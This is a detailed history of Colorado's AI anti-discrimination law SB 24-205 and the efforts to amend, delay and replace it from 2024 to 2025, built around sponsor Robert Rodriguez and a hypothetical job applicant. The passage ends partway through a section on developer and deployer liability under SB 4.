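# Robert Rodriguez and the Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205), from passage to replacement

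## How Rodriguez wrote and passed the 2024 law

The Colorado AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205 (SB 205), was a state law against discrimination by artificial intelligence. It covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care, and placed duties on the companies that build such systems and the businesses that use them. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it on May 17, 2024. It was the most comprehensive AI law any American state had passed. It never took effect, because a narrower law replaced it in May 2026.

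The law's prime sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, is a Democrat from Denver and the majority leader of the Colorado Senate. He had earlier sponsored the Colorado Privacy Act of 2021, the third comprehensive data privacy law passed by any state, which led him to work on AI. Pluribus News reported in *Colorado senator defends landmark AI law, open to refinements before 2026* that James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, contacted Rodriguez to learn how he had passed the Colorado law, then sponsored his own privacy law in 2022. In the second half of 2023, the two joined an informal bipartisan group of legislators from across the country who met to learn about AI and agree on common definitions for bills. Maroney drew on that group and a separate Connecticut task force to write his AI bill. He shared it as a template with Rodriguez and with colleagues in Virginia and Vermont, who also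 introduced versions.

Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, told The Colorado Sun (2024) that the bill "basically has its origins in model legislation written by an HR tech company." Workday, which sells human resources software, told the newspaper that it had engaged with lawmakers in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. Both accounts can be true, because the model legislation could have reached Colorado through Connecticut's bill, which Rodriguez said had influenced his.

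### What the signed act required

Suppose Ana, a Colorado resident, applies for a job at a logistics company with 400 employees. The company has bought a tool that scores applications from 0 to 100, and its recruiters interview only applicants who score at least 60. Ana scores 52, so the company rejects her.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), the text that Polis signed, defines a "consequential decision" as one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to, or the cost or terms of, employment, education, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. Her rejection is such a decision. The scoring tool is a "high-risk" system, even though a recruiter sent the rejection, because it makes such a decision or is a "substantial factor" in making it. A substantial factor is an AI output that assists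 in the decision and could alter its outcome. The firm that built the tool is the "developer" and the logistics company is the "deployer."

Starting February 1, 2026, developers and deployers would have to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination." The act defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavors people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic.

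The developer had to give the logistics company a description of the tool's foreseeable uses and known harmful uses, high-level summaries of the types of training data, and an account of the tool's limits, including foreseeable risks of discrimination. It also had to document how it had tested the tool and reduced those risks, and how a person should monitor the tool in use. It had to state on its website which types of high-risk systems it sold and how it managed the risks. If its testing showed that the tool had probably discriminated against applicants, or a customer credibly reported that it had, the developer had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every known customer. It did not have to disclose trade secrets.

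The logistics company then had to run a risk-management program, which the act measured against recognized standards such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI framework. It also had to complete an impact assessment, a written review of the tool's purpose, inputs, outputs, performance, risks of discrimination and the steps taken against those risks. The company had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification to the tool. Separately, it had to review the tool every year to check that it was not discriminating.

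Before making its decision, the company would have had to tell Ana that an AI system would play a substantial part, what the system was for, and how to reach the company. After rejecting her, it would have had to give her the principal reasons, including how far the score had contributed, what type of data the tool had processed, and where the data came from. If the tool had wrongly recorded a two-year gap in her work history, the company would have had to let her correct the record and appeal, with a human reviewing the appeal if technically feasible, but it would not have had to hire her.

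Ana could not sue under SB 205 either, though she kept any claims she had under other discrimination laws. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, treating a violation as a deceptive trade practice under the state's consumer protection law. The attorney general could demand the developer's documentation and the company's impact assessments. If a business had followed the act and the attorney general's rules, the court would presume it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. A business also had a defense if it found and fixed a violation through user feedback, testing or internal review while following a recognized risk framework.

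The law exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees from the risk-management program, the impact assessment, the annual review and the public website statement. If Ana's employer had been a shop with 30 workers, it could have used this exemption as long as it did not train the tool on its own data, used the tool as the developer intended, and passed on to consumers any comparable impact assessment that the developer supplied. It would still have owed Ana reasonable care, both notices, the chance to correct her data and the appeal.

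### The first draft and the April hearing

Rodriguez's original bill was broader than the law that passed. The introduced version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), dated April 10, 2024, also regulated general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Developers of these models would have had to document training and testing, keep a copyright policy and publish a detailed summary of the training content. Two other sections would have required developers to mark AI-made images, audio and video so that people could detect them, and deployers to disclose such content to consumers. The main duties would have started on July 1, 2025, and the bill included no right of appeal.

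The Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill two weeks later, on April 24, with the session due to end on May 8. Rodriguez brought a rewrite, amendment L.001. The Sum & Substance's *Legislators give first nod to precedent-setting artificial intelligence regulation bill* (2024), the fullest account of the day, reported that he had rewritten large parts of the bill to keep pace with changes to the Connecticut version. The site appears to have ties to the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, a party to the dispute, so its emphasis needs some caution, though it quotes the bill's sponsor and labor critics at length.

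That rewrite, L.001 (the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*, 2024), moved the start date to October 1, 2025, and dropped the deployer's separate duty to disclose synthetic content. It was otherwise tougher than the original. It gave consumers an appeal with human review, and it required deployers to explain the system's logic and key parameters to each consumer and to share the results of the latest impact assessment. Rodriguez also changed the test for a high-risk system from whether a company had "specifically developed and marketed" it for consequential decisions to what the system did once in use.

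Every witness wanted the committee to amend or kill the bill, except a group of students whom Rodriguez had not expected. Loren Furman, president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, and Michael McReynolds of the governor's Office of Information Technology both proposed a task force to study the subject instead. McReynolds warned that rules that seemed sensible at the time could soon be obsolete. Jon Nordmark, who runs Iterate.AI, said his company would probably have to lay off software developers to pay lawyers.

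Other founders talked about leaving the state. Logan Cerkovnik of Thumper.AI called the bill a de facto ban on releasing open-source models. The text only partly supports that claim, since L.001 exempted models from the general-purpose duties if the developer released them under an open-source license and made their parameters public. But the exemption did not cover the duties on high-risk systems, and the developer had to prove that it qualified. Mike Boucher of Santa Technologies objected that the bill regulated the means of generating content when the harm lay in the false content itself.

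The Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's labor federation, opposed the bill as too weak. Its lobbyist, Kjersten Forseth, said the bill relied on companies to report on themselves, left its definitions too open to enforce, and protected developers with rebuttable presumptions. She called self-regulation in the name of innovation "a cloak with a dagger hidden in it." The attorney general's office, which would have to enforce the law, also testified that it feared the bill had too few guardrails.

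Rodriguez told the committee that he was trying to "build a chassis for common-sense base regulations." He meant basic requirements for accountability, assessment and disclosure, to which the state could add details as the technology changed, as it was then doing with his privacy act. He responded to the call for a task force by saying that the long rulemaking period would serve the same purpose without delaying the law, and that Colorado could not wait for Congress. His response addressed the details that the attorney general could settle by rule, but not the complaint about the definitions, which only the legislature could change because they were in the statute. The committee advanced the bill 3–2 on party lines.

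### What Rodriguez gave up, and the final votes

Eight days later, on May 2, Rodriguez replaced the whole text again on the Senate floor. This second rewrite, amendment L.003, contains most of his concessions (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Floor Amendment*, 2024).

| | Introduced, April 10 | L.001, April 24 | L.003, May 2 | Signed act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties start | July 1, 2025 | October 1, 2025 | February 1, 2026 | February 1, 2026 |
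| General-purpose models | Documentation duties | Documentation duties, somewhat trimmed | None | None |
| Synthetic content | Developers mark it, deployers disclose it | Developers mark it | None | None |
| Right to cure | 60 days, until June 30, 2026 | 60 days, until June 30, 2026 | None | None, but curing a violation is part of a defense |
| Consumer's appeal | None | Human review if feasible | Same, but consumer must first show an error | Human review if feasible |
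| Deployers under 50 employees | No exemption | No exemption | Partial exemption | Partial exemption |
| Enforcement | Attorney general and district attorneys | Attorney general and district attorneys | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

The specific complaints of Cerkovnik and Boucher no longer applied once the sections on general-purpose models and synthetic content were gone. L.003 also removed criminal justice and utilities from the list of consequential decisions. It exempted most chatbots that only answer questions or make recommendations, if their terms of use forbade discriminatory or harmful content. It treated banks and insurers as compliant if they were already subject to comparable rules. It also reduced the explanation required for each consumer to a plain description of the system and its purpose.

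Some of the changes were unfavorable to business. The first two versions of the bill gave a company that had broken the law 60 days to fix the problem before the state could act, if the attorney general or district attorney judged a cure warranted. L.003 removed this right to cure. It also let the attorney general demand documents without tying the request to an investigation, and under it a company would be presumed to have used reasonable care only if it followed the attorney general's future rules as well as the statute. These last two changes gave more power to the attorney general's office, which had asked for stronger guardrails.

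The amendments do not show who requested which clause. Ruthie Barko of TechNet, a technology industry group, said she and other industry leaders had worked with the sponsors throughout on amendments to protect Colorado's technology economy. She said these improved the bill but did not resolve most of their concerns. Rodriguez acknowledged on the Senate floor on May 3 that the bill had narrowed. "This bill started with a much broader scope of technologies being contemplated," he said, and it now focused mainly on discrimination by high-risk systems.

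Further amendments between May 3 and May 8 favored companies in some places and consumers in others. L.003 had covered any use of AI that "materially increases the risk" of unlawful discrimination, while the final act required that discrimination actually result. Companies lost the right to withhold anything they considered confidential or proprietary, and kept only narrower grounds such as trade secrets. Consumers no longer had to demonstrate a material error before a human would review their case. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, objected to the appeal provision in a letter to Polis. It argued that because people could not know whether an algorithm had discriminated against them, they could appeal any decision "simply because it was adverse." That was a fair reading of the final text, which no longer included the L.003 clause that would have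 limited such appeals.

According to the Colorado General Assembly's official history, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Senate first passed the bill 23–11 on May 3. The House, where Representatives Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel sponsored it, passed it 41–22 on May 8, the last day of the session. The Senate accepted the House's changes the same day and passed the bill again, 28–7. The whole process took four weeks. About half a dozen House Democrats voted no, and one Democrat and six Republicans opposed the bill in the final Senate vote, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024).

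Rodriguez and Maroney had planned matching bills so that companies would face the same rules in two states and other states could copy them. But as SB 205 neared its final votes, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, announced that he would veto Maroney's bill, and it died in the Connecticut House. Rodriguez could drop his own bill or make Colorado the only state with such a law. The Polis administration was still asking for a task force. Rodriguez went ahead, which gave his opponents a stronger argument than they had had in April, because the common standard meant to prevent a patchwork of state laws would now apply only in Colorado.

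### Polis's signing statement

In Colorado, too, people at the Capitol talked of a veto. Polis, an internet entrepreneur in the late 1990s, told reporters in early May that he was comfortable with the bill because the long delay before it took effect left time to improve it. He signed it on May 17 "with reservations," which he set out in a letter to the legislature.

Polis objected that discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct, whereas SB 205 regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. The Colorado Sun drew the same contrast in its report. The difference was smaller than this suggests, because federal employment law had for decades allowed claims over practices that unintentionally disadvantage a protected group, and SB 205 covered only treatment or impact that was already "unlawful." The duty to look for discrimination before anyone had complained of it was more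 novel.

Polis's second objection was to that duty. He wrote that the act created a "complex compliance regime" for every developer and deployer doing business in Colorado, citing the reports that developers owed to deployers and the attorney general, the notices to consumers and the appeals. The exemption for small deployers partly addressed this objection, but it didn't cover small developers, so a three-person startup selling a hiring tool had to provide the same documentation as a large software company.

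Polis also feared that separate state laws would slow innovation and deter competition, and he wanted a single federal approach instead. He hoped the bill would further "the conversation, especially at the national level," as Bloomberg Government quoted him in *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). If Congress did not displace state rules, he wanted the legislature to amend SB 205 in line with evidence-based recommendations. Yet by signing the bill, he created the first piece of the patchwork he was warning about. He credited the sponsors' aim of preventing discrimination and asked legislators to "significantly improve" the law before February 2026 (quoted in Workforce Bulletin, 2024). A separate bill from the same session had enlarged a state task force on AI, which could take up the work.

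Few of those involved were content with the result. Scherer thought the enforcement provisions "very weak" and the small-business exemption far too broad, yet he considered the bill as good as he could have hoped for. Workday congratulated Polis on the bill, but on May 24 a coalition of business groups wrote to him that "the overwhelming majority of our concerns remain unaddressed" (AFSA, *SB24-205, Industry Concerns*, 2024). The day before, Rodriguez had spoken at an online event that Pluribus News held for legislators from at least a dozen states. He took the complaints from both sides as a sign that he had struck a balance, again described the act as a floor or a chassis, and said of the revisions Polis wanted, "I commit to get this right."

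## The attempt to revise the law, June 2024 to May 2025

In May 2024, Rodriguez promised to "get this right." He told Pluribus News that he expected a state task force and the attorney general's rulemaking to make the law "more workable." Three weeks later, he agreed to much more than those two measures.

By then, about 200 technology executives and venture capitalists had complained to Polis about SB 205, The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. One of them, Dan Caruso, founder of the telecom company Zayo, heard about the bill only after it became law. He thought a grocery store using AI to scan merchandise at the register might face new reporting requirements. SB 205 did not impose them, because adding up groceries is not a consequential decision and the act's only duty for ordinary AI systems was to tell consumers they were dealing with AI if this was not obvious. Caruso also worried that investors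 would avoid Colorado startups, which could happen even if they had misread the law.

On June 13, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez published an open letter promising to revise the law before it took effect. They proposed five changes:

1. **Narrow the definition of AI systems to the most high-risk ones.** SB 205 already put most of its duties on high-risk systems, so a narrower definition would have mattered only if it freed some of those, such as tools that assist a human decision-maker.
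2. **Regulate the developers of high-risk systems rather than smaller companies that use AI inside other firms' software.** SB 205 placed duties on both, with only a partial exemption for small deployers.
3. **Replace proactive disclosure with investigations by the attorney general after the fact.** Companies would no longer have had to report discrimination that they discovered in their own systems. The wording was loose enough to cover notices to consumers too.
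4. **Treat the right of appeal as a right to go to the attorney general.** Ana, the rejected job applicant, could have reported the logistics company to the state, but the company would not have had to let a person review her case.
5. **Consider other ways to welcome innovation, especially by early-stage companies.** This named no provision, though SB 205 had no exemption for small developers.

The three also wrote that they would "remain open to delays" so that Colorado's law could match those of other states.

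During the 2024 session, Rodriguez had said the bill required only three things of companies: notices to consumers, risk assessments, and an accountability report when a tool caused discrimination. In the letter's third proposal, he was offering to give up at least the last of these. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the changes "would completely neuter the law." He also objected that state leaders had announced them before a task force with labor and consumer members had met.

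### The task force and the two sets of proposals

The Colorado General Assembly created that task force through *House Bill 24-1468* (2024), which Titone sponsored in the House and Polis signed a week before the June letter. Some later reports, including The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* (2025), instead credited Polis with assembling it. The act turned an existing task force on facial recognition into the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, with 26 seats. Polis filled six of them, legislative leaders filled 18, and the attorney general and the state's chief information officer held the other two or sent designees. The Senate president chose Rodriguez as chair, and the House speaker chose Titone as vice chair.

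Several members had already fought over the bill in the spring. Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, Ruthie Barko of TechNet and Jon Nordmark of Iterate.AI served with Scherer and Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO. The members met six times between August 29, 2024, and January 31, 2025, and split into industry and public-interest blocs.

Thirteen labor, consumer and civil rights groups set out their demands in a letter to policymakers, which the Consumer Federation of America (2024) published on December 10. They wanted to keep the broad definition of covered systems, the impact assessments, the explanations and the appeals, and to let consumers and district attorneys sue. Ten days later, both blocs presented detailed proposals to the task force. The industry bloc presented a redline of the statute, *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (Colorado Technology Association,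 TechNet, and Colorado Chamber of Commerce, 2024), and the public-interest groups presented slides titled *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205)*.

| | Industry associations | Public-interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial factor | Clarify it, with wording still under review | Keep it, or widen it to cover more tools that assist human decisions |
| Duty of reasonable care | Keep it, limit developers to known risks, and accept compliance with the statute as proof of care | Replace it with a ban on selling or using discriminatory systems |
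| Small-business exemption | Still under review | Narrow it, and deny it to firms that use AI on large numbers of people |
| Right to cure | 90 days after a notice from the attorney general, before any lawsuit | Only for inadvertent violations that affect fewer than 100 people and that reasonable diligence would not have revealed |
| Right of appeal | Replace it with a chance to report concerns to the attorney general | Keep it, and remove the exception for appeals not in the consumer's "best interest" |

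On appeals, the industry associations asked for what was already in the June letter Rodriguez had signed. Their presenter, Mark Champoux, placed that letter before his own list of changes in *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (2024).

The term "substantial factor" mattered most because it determined which tools the law covered. The public-interest groups feared a narrower test, such as one limited to AI that was the "controlling factor" in a decision. They pointed to New York City's ordinance on AI in hiring, which applied only to tools that replaced or dominated human judgment. Researchers had found that companies almost totally ignored it. An employer could decide for itself that a recruiter had the final say, and so not tell applicants about the tool. Applicants who did not know about the tool could hardly challenge the employer's decision. This was strong evidence against a narrow test,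 although the groups acknowledged that weak enforcement had also led companies to ignore the ordinance.

The industry associations argued that SB 205's duty of care required developers to predict how customers would use their products. They also thought the legislature might have breached the state constitution by letting the attorney general add requirements by rule. The public-interest groups answered that American law prohibits discrimination even when an employer or lender has taken care to avoid it, so a duty of care would hold software to a laxer standard than people.

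The groups also warned that many clauses the industry wanted to reopen were compromises that they disliked too. One was the trade-secret exemption, which they had accepted in 2024 in exchange for removing the wider protection for "confidential or proprietary" information. If the industry reopened it, the groups said, they would ask for the exemption to be removed entirely.

At the last meeting, in January, members argued over whether to extend the small-business exemption to developers. One member proposed dropping exemptions and scaling the requirements to a company's size. Titone thought a company's effect on people mattered more than its headcount, since a small startup could reach millions of users. Rodriguez assured members that the legislature would eventually amend the law, according to the newsletter Byte Back.

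The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) sorted the disputes into four groups:

- **Apparent consensus.** This covered a "handful of relatively minor" changes, none of which the task force identified.
- **Consensus within reach, given more time.** Members agreed that there were problems with the list of consequential decisions, the exemptions, the developers' documents and the timing of impact assessments, but not on the details of a fix.
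- **Consensus that depended on a wider bargain.** Members might agree on a new definition of algorithmic discrimination, for example, if they could first settle what companies had to do to prevent it.
- **Firm disagreement.** All five issues in the table fell here, along with trade secrets, the attorney general's rulemaking power and possibly the start date.

The task force made no substantive recommendation on the last group, so Rodriguez had to draft a bill himself on the questions that had divided the members for five months.

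### What SB 318 would have changed

Rodriguez and Titone introduced the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318* (2025) on April 28, 2025, nine days before the session had to end. The bill would have repealed the duty of reasonable care for developers and deployers, without adding the ban that the public-interest groups had wanted in its place. It would also have redefined algorithmic discrimination, in wording close to the industry's, as the use of an AI system that results in a violation of local, state or federal anti-discrimination law. The new definition would have changed less than the repeal, because SB 205 was already limited to unlawful discrimination.

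Rodriguez kept "substantial factor" as the test for notices to consumers but wrote a narrower one for the costlier duties. Risk-management programs, impact assessments, corrections and appeals would have been required only where AI was the "principal basis" of a decision, meaning that no human was meaningfully involved. To be meaningfully involved, a person had to seriously consider the available data and have the authority to change the outcome. The public-interest groups had warned about this kind of test, in which the employer would usually judge how seriously its own recruiters had considered the data. Unlike in New York, however, the company would generally still have had to tell people about the tool.

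SB 318 also expanded the exemption for small deployers. The limit would rise from 50 employees to 500 worldwide in January 2027, then fall to 250 in April 2028 and 100 in April 2029. Unlike the old exemption, the new one would also free these companies from having to offer corrections and appeals.

A separate, broader exemption covered hiring. From April 2026, an employer of any size could have used AI to recruit outside candidates without any of the deployer's duties, if it used the tool as the developer intended, did not let the tool learn from the employer's own data, and gave consumers access to a suitable impact assessment from the developer. A size limit of 500 employees would have applied from April 2027, falling to 250 in April 2029 and 15 in April 2030. The logistics company that rejected Ana has 400 employees, so it could have avoided notifying her, explaining the rejection or hearing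 an appeal until April 2029.

For developers, SB 318 addressed some of the complaints of 2024. Startups with little investment and revenue would have been exempt from some documentation duties as long as their systems made few consequential decisions. The limit on those decisions would have fallen from 10,000 a year to 2,500. Developers that openly released their models' weights would have had almost no duties under the act.

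The bill would have kept a much narrower right of appeal. A consumer could have appealed only if the decision rested on incorrect personal data or on unlawful information or inferences. Even then, the consumer could not have appealed a "time-limited" decision, about an opportunity with a preset end date, or a "competitive" one, in which one person's success means another's rejection. The bill gave a job with no remaining openings as an example, so Ana could not have appealed once the company had filled the position, even if the hiring exemption had not applied.

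Rodriguez's revision would also have ended the requirement that developers and deployers tell the attorney general when they discovered that a system had discriminated. The attorney general could still have demanded their records, without needing the "reasonable cause" that the industry associations had wanted to require.

SB 318's seven-day cure period was much shorter than the industry's 90 days, and it was one condition of a defense in court rather than a grace period before enforcement. To use the defense, a company had to fix the violation within seven days of discovering it and show that the violation was inadvertent, did not result from negligence and affected fewer than 1,000 consumers. The company also had to have complied with the rest of the act and followed a recognized risk framework. SB 205's own defense had no deadline and no limit on the number of people affected, so SB 318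 was stricter on both points.

The public-interest groups gained most on disclosure. Companies would have had to name the tool and its developer, and explain which personal traits it assessed, how it did so and why those traits were relevant. A company that could not provide accurate disclosures could not have used the tool. Impact assessments would have had to cover accessibility and possible violations of labor, privacy and consumer law, a requirement close to the one in the groups' December draft. The notices would have begun on May 1, 2026, and most other duties on January 1, 2027, along with the attorney general's power to enforce the act.

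### The hearing of May 5, 2025

Rodriguez presented the bill to the Senate Business, Labor and Technology Committee. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25-318* (2025) lists nine witnesses, none in support. Four people from the Colorado Technology Association and one from the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce opposed it. TechNet, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Colorado Bankers Association asked for amendments, and the AFL-CIO was neutral.

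He also distributed amendment L.017, which would have replaced the bill's entire text. According to KUNC's *Attempt to tweak Colorado’s first-in-the-nation artificial intelligence law is killed* (2025), he planned to delay the law's start from February 1 to April 14, 2026. The next session would open on January 14, so legislators would have had three months instead of 18 days to agree on changes. Brittany Morris Saunders, the technology association's president, wanted a delay to the end of 2026. She argued that Colorado was still the only state with such a law, since bills elsewhere had stalled or been vetoed.

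Companies also had only a week to study the 36-page bill. Seth Sternberg, a task force member and the chief executive of the technology firm Honor, called it "a last-minute, poorly executed patch." TechNet still wanted fewer appeals, a clearer definition of consequential decisions, firmer safe harbors and more time to cure violations.

Jenifer Waller, who represented the banks, said that the bill would cover every card or checking transaction that a fraud-detection system approved or denied, and that banks would have to notify customers whenever they blocked one. Her concern had some basis in the text, which added "banking transactions" to the list of consequential decisions and counted the denial of a service as adverse. The bill exempted anti-fraud tools, but not those that were a substantial factor in such a decision. Another clause protected a company's ability to prevent fraud, but it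 did not clearly excuse a bank from sending the notices.

Forseth was impatient with these objections. "We gave industry 90% of what they wanted," she told the committee, adding that it was still not enough because technology companies could not agree among themselves. She meant that labor and consumer groups had accepted most of the industry's demands, while workers still did not know when companies used AI on them. Taken literally, 90 percent is too high, because the industry did not get its 90-day cure period, its replacement for appeals or its limit on the attorney general's demands for records. It got the narrower definition of discrimination, the end of self-reporting, larger exemptions and a delay of most duties to 2027. It was also getting the repeal of the duty of care, even though its own December draft had proposed to keep that duty.

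Rodriguez asked Saunders whether the bill was at least an improvement. She replied that if her board had thought so, it would have asked for amendments instead of opposing the bill.

Mark Baisley, a Republican senator who had served on the task force, then offered amendment L.014. The minutes do not describe its contents, but it would probably have delayed the law to January 2027. Government Technology's *Colorado House Fails in Late-Night Move to Slow AI Rules* (2025) reported that some had sought a delay of about that length through SB 318. Rodriguez and the committee's three other Democrats defeated the amendment, 4–3. Less than a minute later, at 12:15 p.m., Rodriguez moved to postpone his own bill indefinitely. The motion passed 5–2, with one Republican, Larry Liston, joining the Democrats.

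"Both sides were not happy with the bill," Rodriguez said afterward. A year earlier he had taken similar discontent as a sign of balance. He blamed "an industry that's never been regulated" for fighting a bill about trust and transparency. Because he shelved it, companies would still face nearly everything they had asked him to remove, starting February 1, 2026. Consumers kept the duty of care and the broader right to appeal, but did not get the more detailed notices in the bill.

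### The delay letter and Titone's filibuster

The decision appeared to surprise Polis, who told a reporter that afternoon that he had no update on the bill. Later that day he and Weiser wrote to legislators, this time without Rodriguez, asking them to "take action now" and delay the law until January 2027. Denver Mayor Mike Johnston, U.S. Senator Michael Bennet and U.S. Representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen also signed. Bennet and Weiser were running to succeed Polis. The signers wanted to give consumer advocates, businesses and other states time to agree on a framework. By then, a new bill could not pass before the session ended on May 7.

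Supporters of a delay therefore turned to a bill that was still pending, Senate Bill 25-322, which concerned the attorney general's handling of consumer protection claims. At about 10:30 p.m. on May 6, Representative William Lindstedt, a Democrat, moved to amend it to delay the AI Act until January 2027. The House had to give the bill preliminary approval by midnight to leave time for a final vote the next day. Majority Leader Monica Duran had already limited debate to an hour.

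Titone fought the delay. She offered April 14, 2026, the date Rodriguez had proposed the day before, but the House rejected it. If companies kept getting more time, she argued, "they're going to try to repeal the law." She also complained that AI companies had started calling legislators in alarm only after Rodriguez shelved SB 318.

The House approved the amended bill on a voice vote after 11:30 p.m. It still had to adopt a formal report of that vote, and members could propose changes to the report. Duran tried to prevent this but lost the vote, 30–34, according to Colorado Politics' *Fix to 2024 AI bill causes tension, Democrat legislator sinks efforts* (2025). Titone and Representative Yara Zokaie, another Democrat, had several amendments ready, and Titone talked through them until 11:59. Duran then interrupted her to postpone the remaining business until Wednesday. House Speaker Julie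 McCluskie said that running past midnight would have ended the House's session a day early, with more than a dozen other bills unfinished.

The delay failed along with SB 322, the bill that contained it. Titone suggested that the task force could meet again and have a bill ready for January. Lindstedt had warned during the debate that without a delay, legislators might have to return for a special session later in 2025.

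## The August 2025 special session and the delay to June 2026

Polis called the special session that Lindstedt had warned of mainly to close a $783 million gap in Colorado's budget, caused by a federal tax and spending law that President Donald Trump had signed on July 4. The session began on August 21. In his order of August 6, printed in the Colorado Senate's *Senate Journal* (2025), Polis also put SB 205 on the agenda because of its cost. He estimated that state agencies would spend nearly $5 million a year to comply, and would need extra money that fiscal year because the law was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. He asked legislators to make SB 205 simpler and cheaper, and to consider delaying it.

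Five million dollars was less than 1 percent of the shortfall, so the budget alone hardly explains the request. Timing explains more, because the next regular session would open only 18 days before SB 205 took effect, and Polis had already failed to get a delay in May.

Rodriguez objected to the timing. "We shouldn't be focusing on this in special session," he told The Colorado Sun. He had been ready to negotiate all summer so that legislators could act as soon as the 2026 session started. He was also unsure how they could pass a bill in three days, the session's likely length, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Still, he said he "really hoped" to broker an agreement to rein in an industry he compared to "kids running with scissors."

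### SB 4 and its three rivals

Michael Simon, in *Colorado’s AI Act*, an article for the website Business Law Today, counted four competing bills:

- **SB 4**, which Rodriguez sponsored with Titone and Representative Jennifer Bacon, would have replaced SB 205 with a disclosure law, the "Colorado Artificial Intelligence Sunshine Act."
- **SB 25B-008**, from the Republican senator Mark Baisley, would have repealed SB 205 and substituted anti-discrimination language that applied to any technology. A Senate committee killed it on the first day.
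- **HB 25B-1008** was a near-total repeal with minimal disclosures, in Simon's description. By August 24, The Colorado Sun was describing it as a plain delay to October 2026, with support from both parties, the tech industry and schools.
- **HB 25B-1009** would have limited the law to employment and public safety, delayed it and added exemptions.

As introduced, *Senate Bill 25B-004* dropped most of SB 205's internal requirements for companies. It imposed no duty of reasonable care and required no risk-management program, impact assessment or annual review. Companies would no longer have had to tell the attorney general when they discovered discrimination, and consumers would have lost the right to appeal to a human reviewer.

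The bill kept the disclosures and made some of them more detailed. Developers would have had to tell their customers how a tool might break state consumer protection or civil rights law, what they had done about those risks, and which uses they intended. Before using the tool on Ana, the logistics company would have had to tell her its name, version number, and developer, and the stage of the hiring process at which the company would use it. Within 30 days of using it, the company would have had to send her a list of the twenty personal characteristics that had most influenced her score, or all of them if there were fewer. These could have included her work history, her location, or an inference about a group she belonged to. She could then have seen and corrected the data.

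Simon describes the list as something companies had to give people after an adverse decision, but the introduced text covered everyone affected, including applicants the company hired.

SB 4 also covered some companies that SB 205 did not. It applied to any tool that informed or influenced a major decision, even if the tool was not a substantial factor, and it had no exemption for small deployers. Rodriguez called SB 4 a stepped-down approach. It did reduce the paperwork inside companies, but it did not reduce the number of companies covered.

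### From the first hearing to the Sunday deal

In May, none of the listed witnesses had supported SB 318. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25B-004* (2025) lists 45 witnesses on SB 4 on August 21, of whom 26 supported the bill, 14 asked for amendments, three opposed it and two were neutral. The supporters included AARP, the ACLU of Colorado, Consumer Reports, and Kjersten Forseth of the AFL-CIO, who had opposed the original bill in 2024 as too weak. TechNet, the Colorado Technology Association, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and the governor's Office of Information Technology were among those asking for amendments.

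Rodriguez made his first concessions that afternoon. He excluded banks' anti-fraud tools, along with the routine card and account transactions that Jenifer Waller had raised on the banks' behalf in May. He exempted developers who released every component of a system for anyone to use and modify. He also let public bodies answer people through open-records requests instead of sending them the list of characteristics. The Business, Labor and Technology Committee then approved the bill 4–3 on party lines, but it stalled before its next committee, Appropriations.

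On Saturday, August 23, Rodriguez used his power as majority leader to enlarge that committee's Democratic majority from 4–3 to 5–2 and leave out Jeff Bridges, a Democrat who appeared to oppose the bill. This was highly unusual in the middle of a session, and it probably saved SB 4. On Sunday, the committee's chair, Democrat Judy Amabile, voted no with both remaining Republicans, and the bill passed 4–3. On the old committee, her vote and those of three Republicans would have been enough to defeat it.

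Amabile complained that "every single little fiefdom of stakeholder groups" was fighting, and feared that legislators were rushing and would cause unintended consequences. Mike Weissman, another Democrat, said he was voting yes to keep negotiations going.

Rodriguez also agreed that Sunday to move the start date from February to May 2026. He said the state needed the time to find out which government agencies were using AI and how. He had already offered to start the law on April 14 in his last draft of SB 318, so the Colorado Sun overstated the change when it called this a big shift for a senator who had been "wholly opposed" to any delay. Simon reports that by Sunday night Rodriguez had also given up the list of twenty characteristics.

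That night, top Democrats told their colleagues that they had the framework of a deal. Rodriguez was more careful. "There's no deal yet," he said. "There's discussion." House Democrats who opposed HB 1008 let it pass a preliminary vote without debate, which kept it available if the talks failed. Representatives of the largest tech companies said they had been cut out of the conversation.

### Who would pay for a violation

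The deal broke down mainly over liability. Suppose Ana sues under an existing discrimination law, and a court finds that the logistics company's use of the scoring tool unlawfully cost her $100,000 in wages. The court holds the developer 30 percent at fault and the logistics company 70 percent.

Colorado normally divides a loss like this by fault. Ana could collect $30,000 from the developer and $70,000 from the company. If the company had gone bankrupt, she might get only the developer's $30,000.

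SB 4 would have overridden that rule and made the developer and the company jointly and severally liable. Ana could have demanded the full $100,000 from either one, but could not have collected it twice. If the developer paid, it would normally have had to recover the company's $70,000 share itself. If the company could not pay, the developer would have borne that loss instead of Ana.

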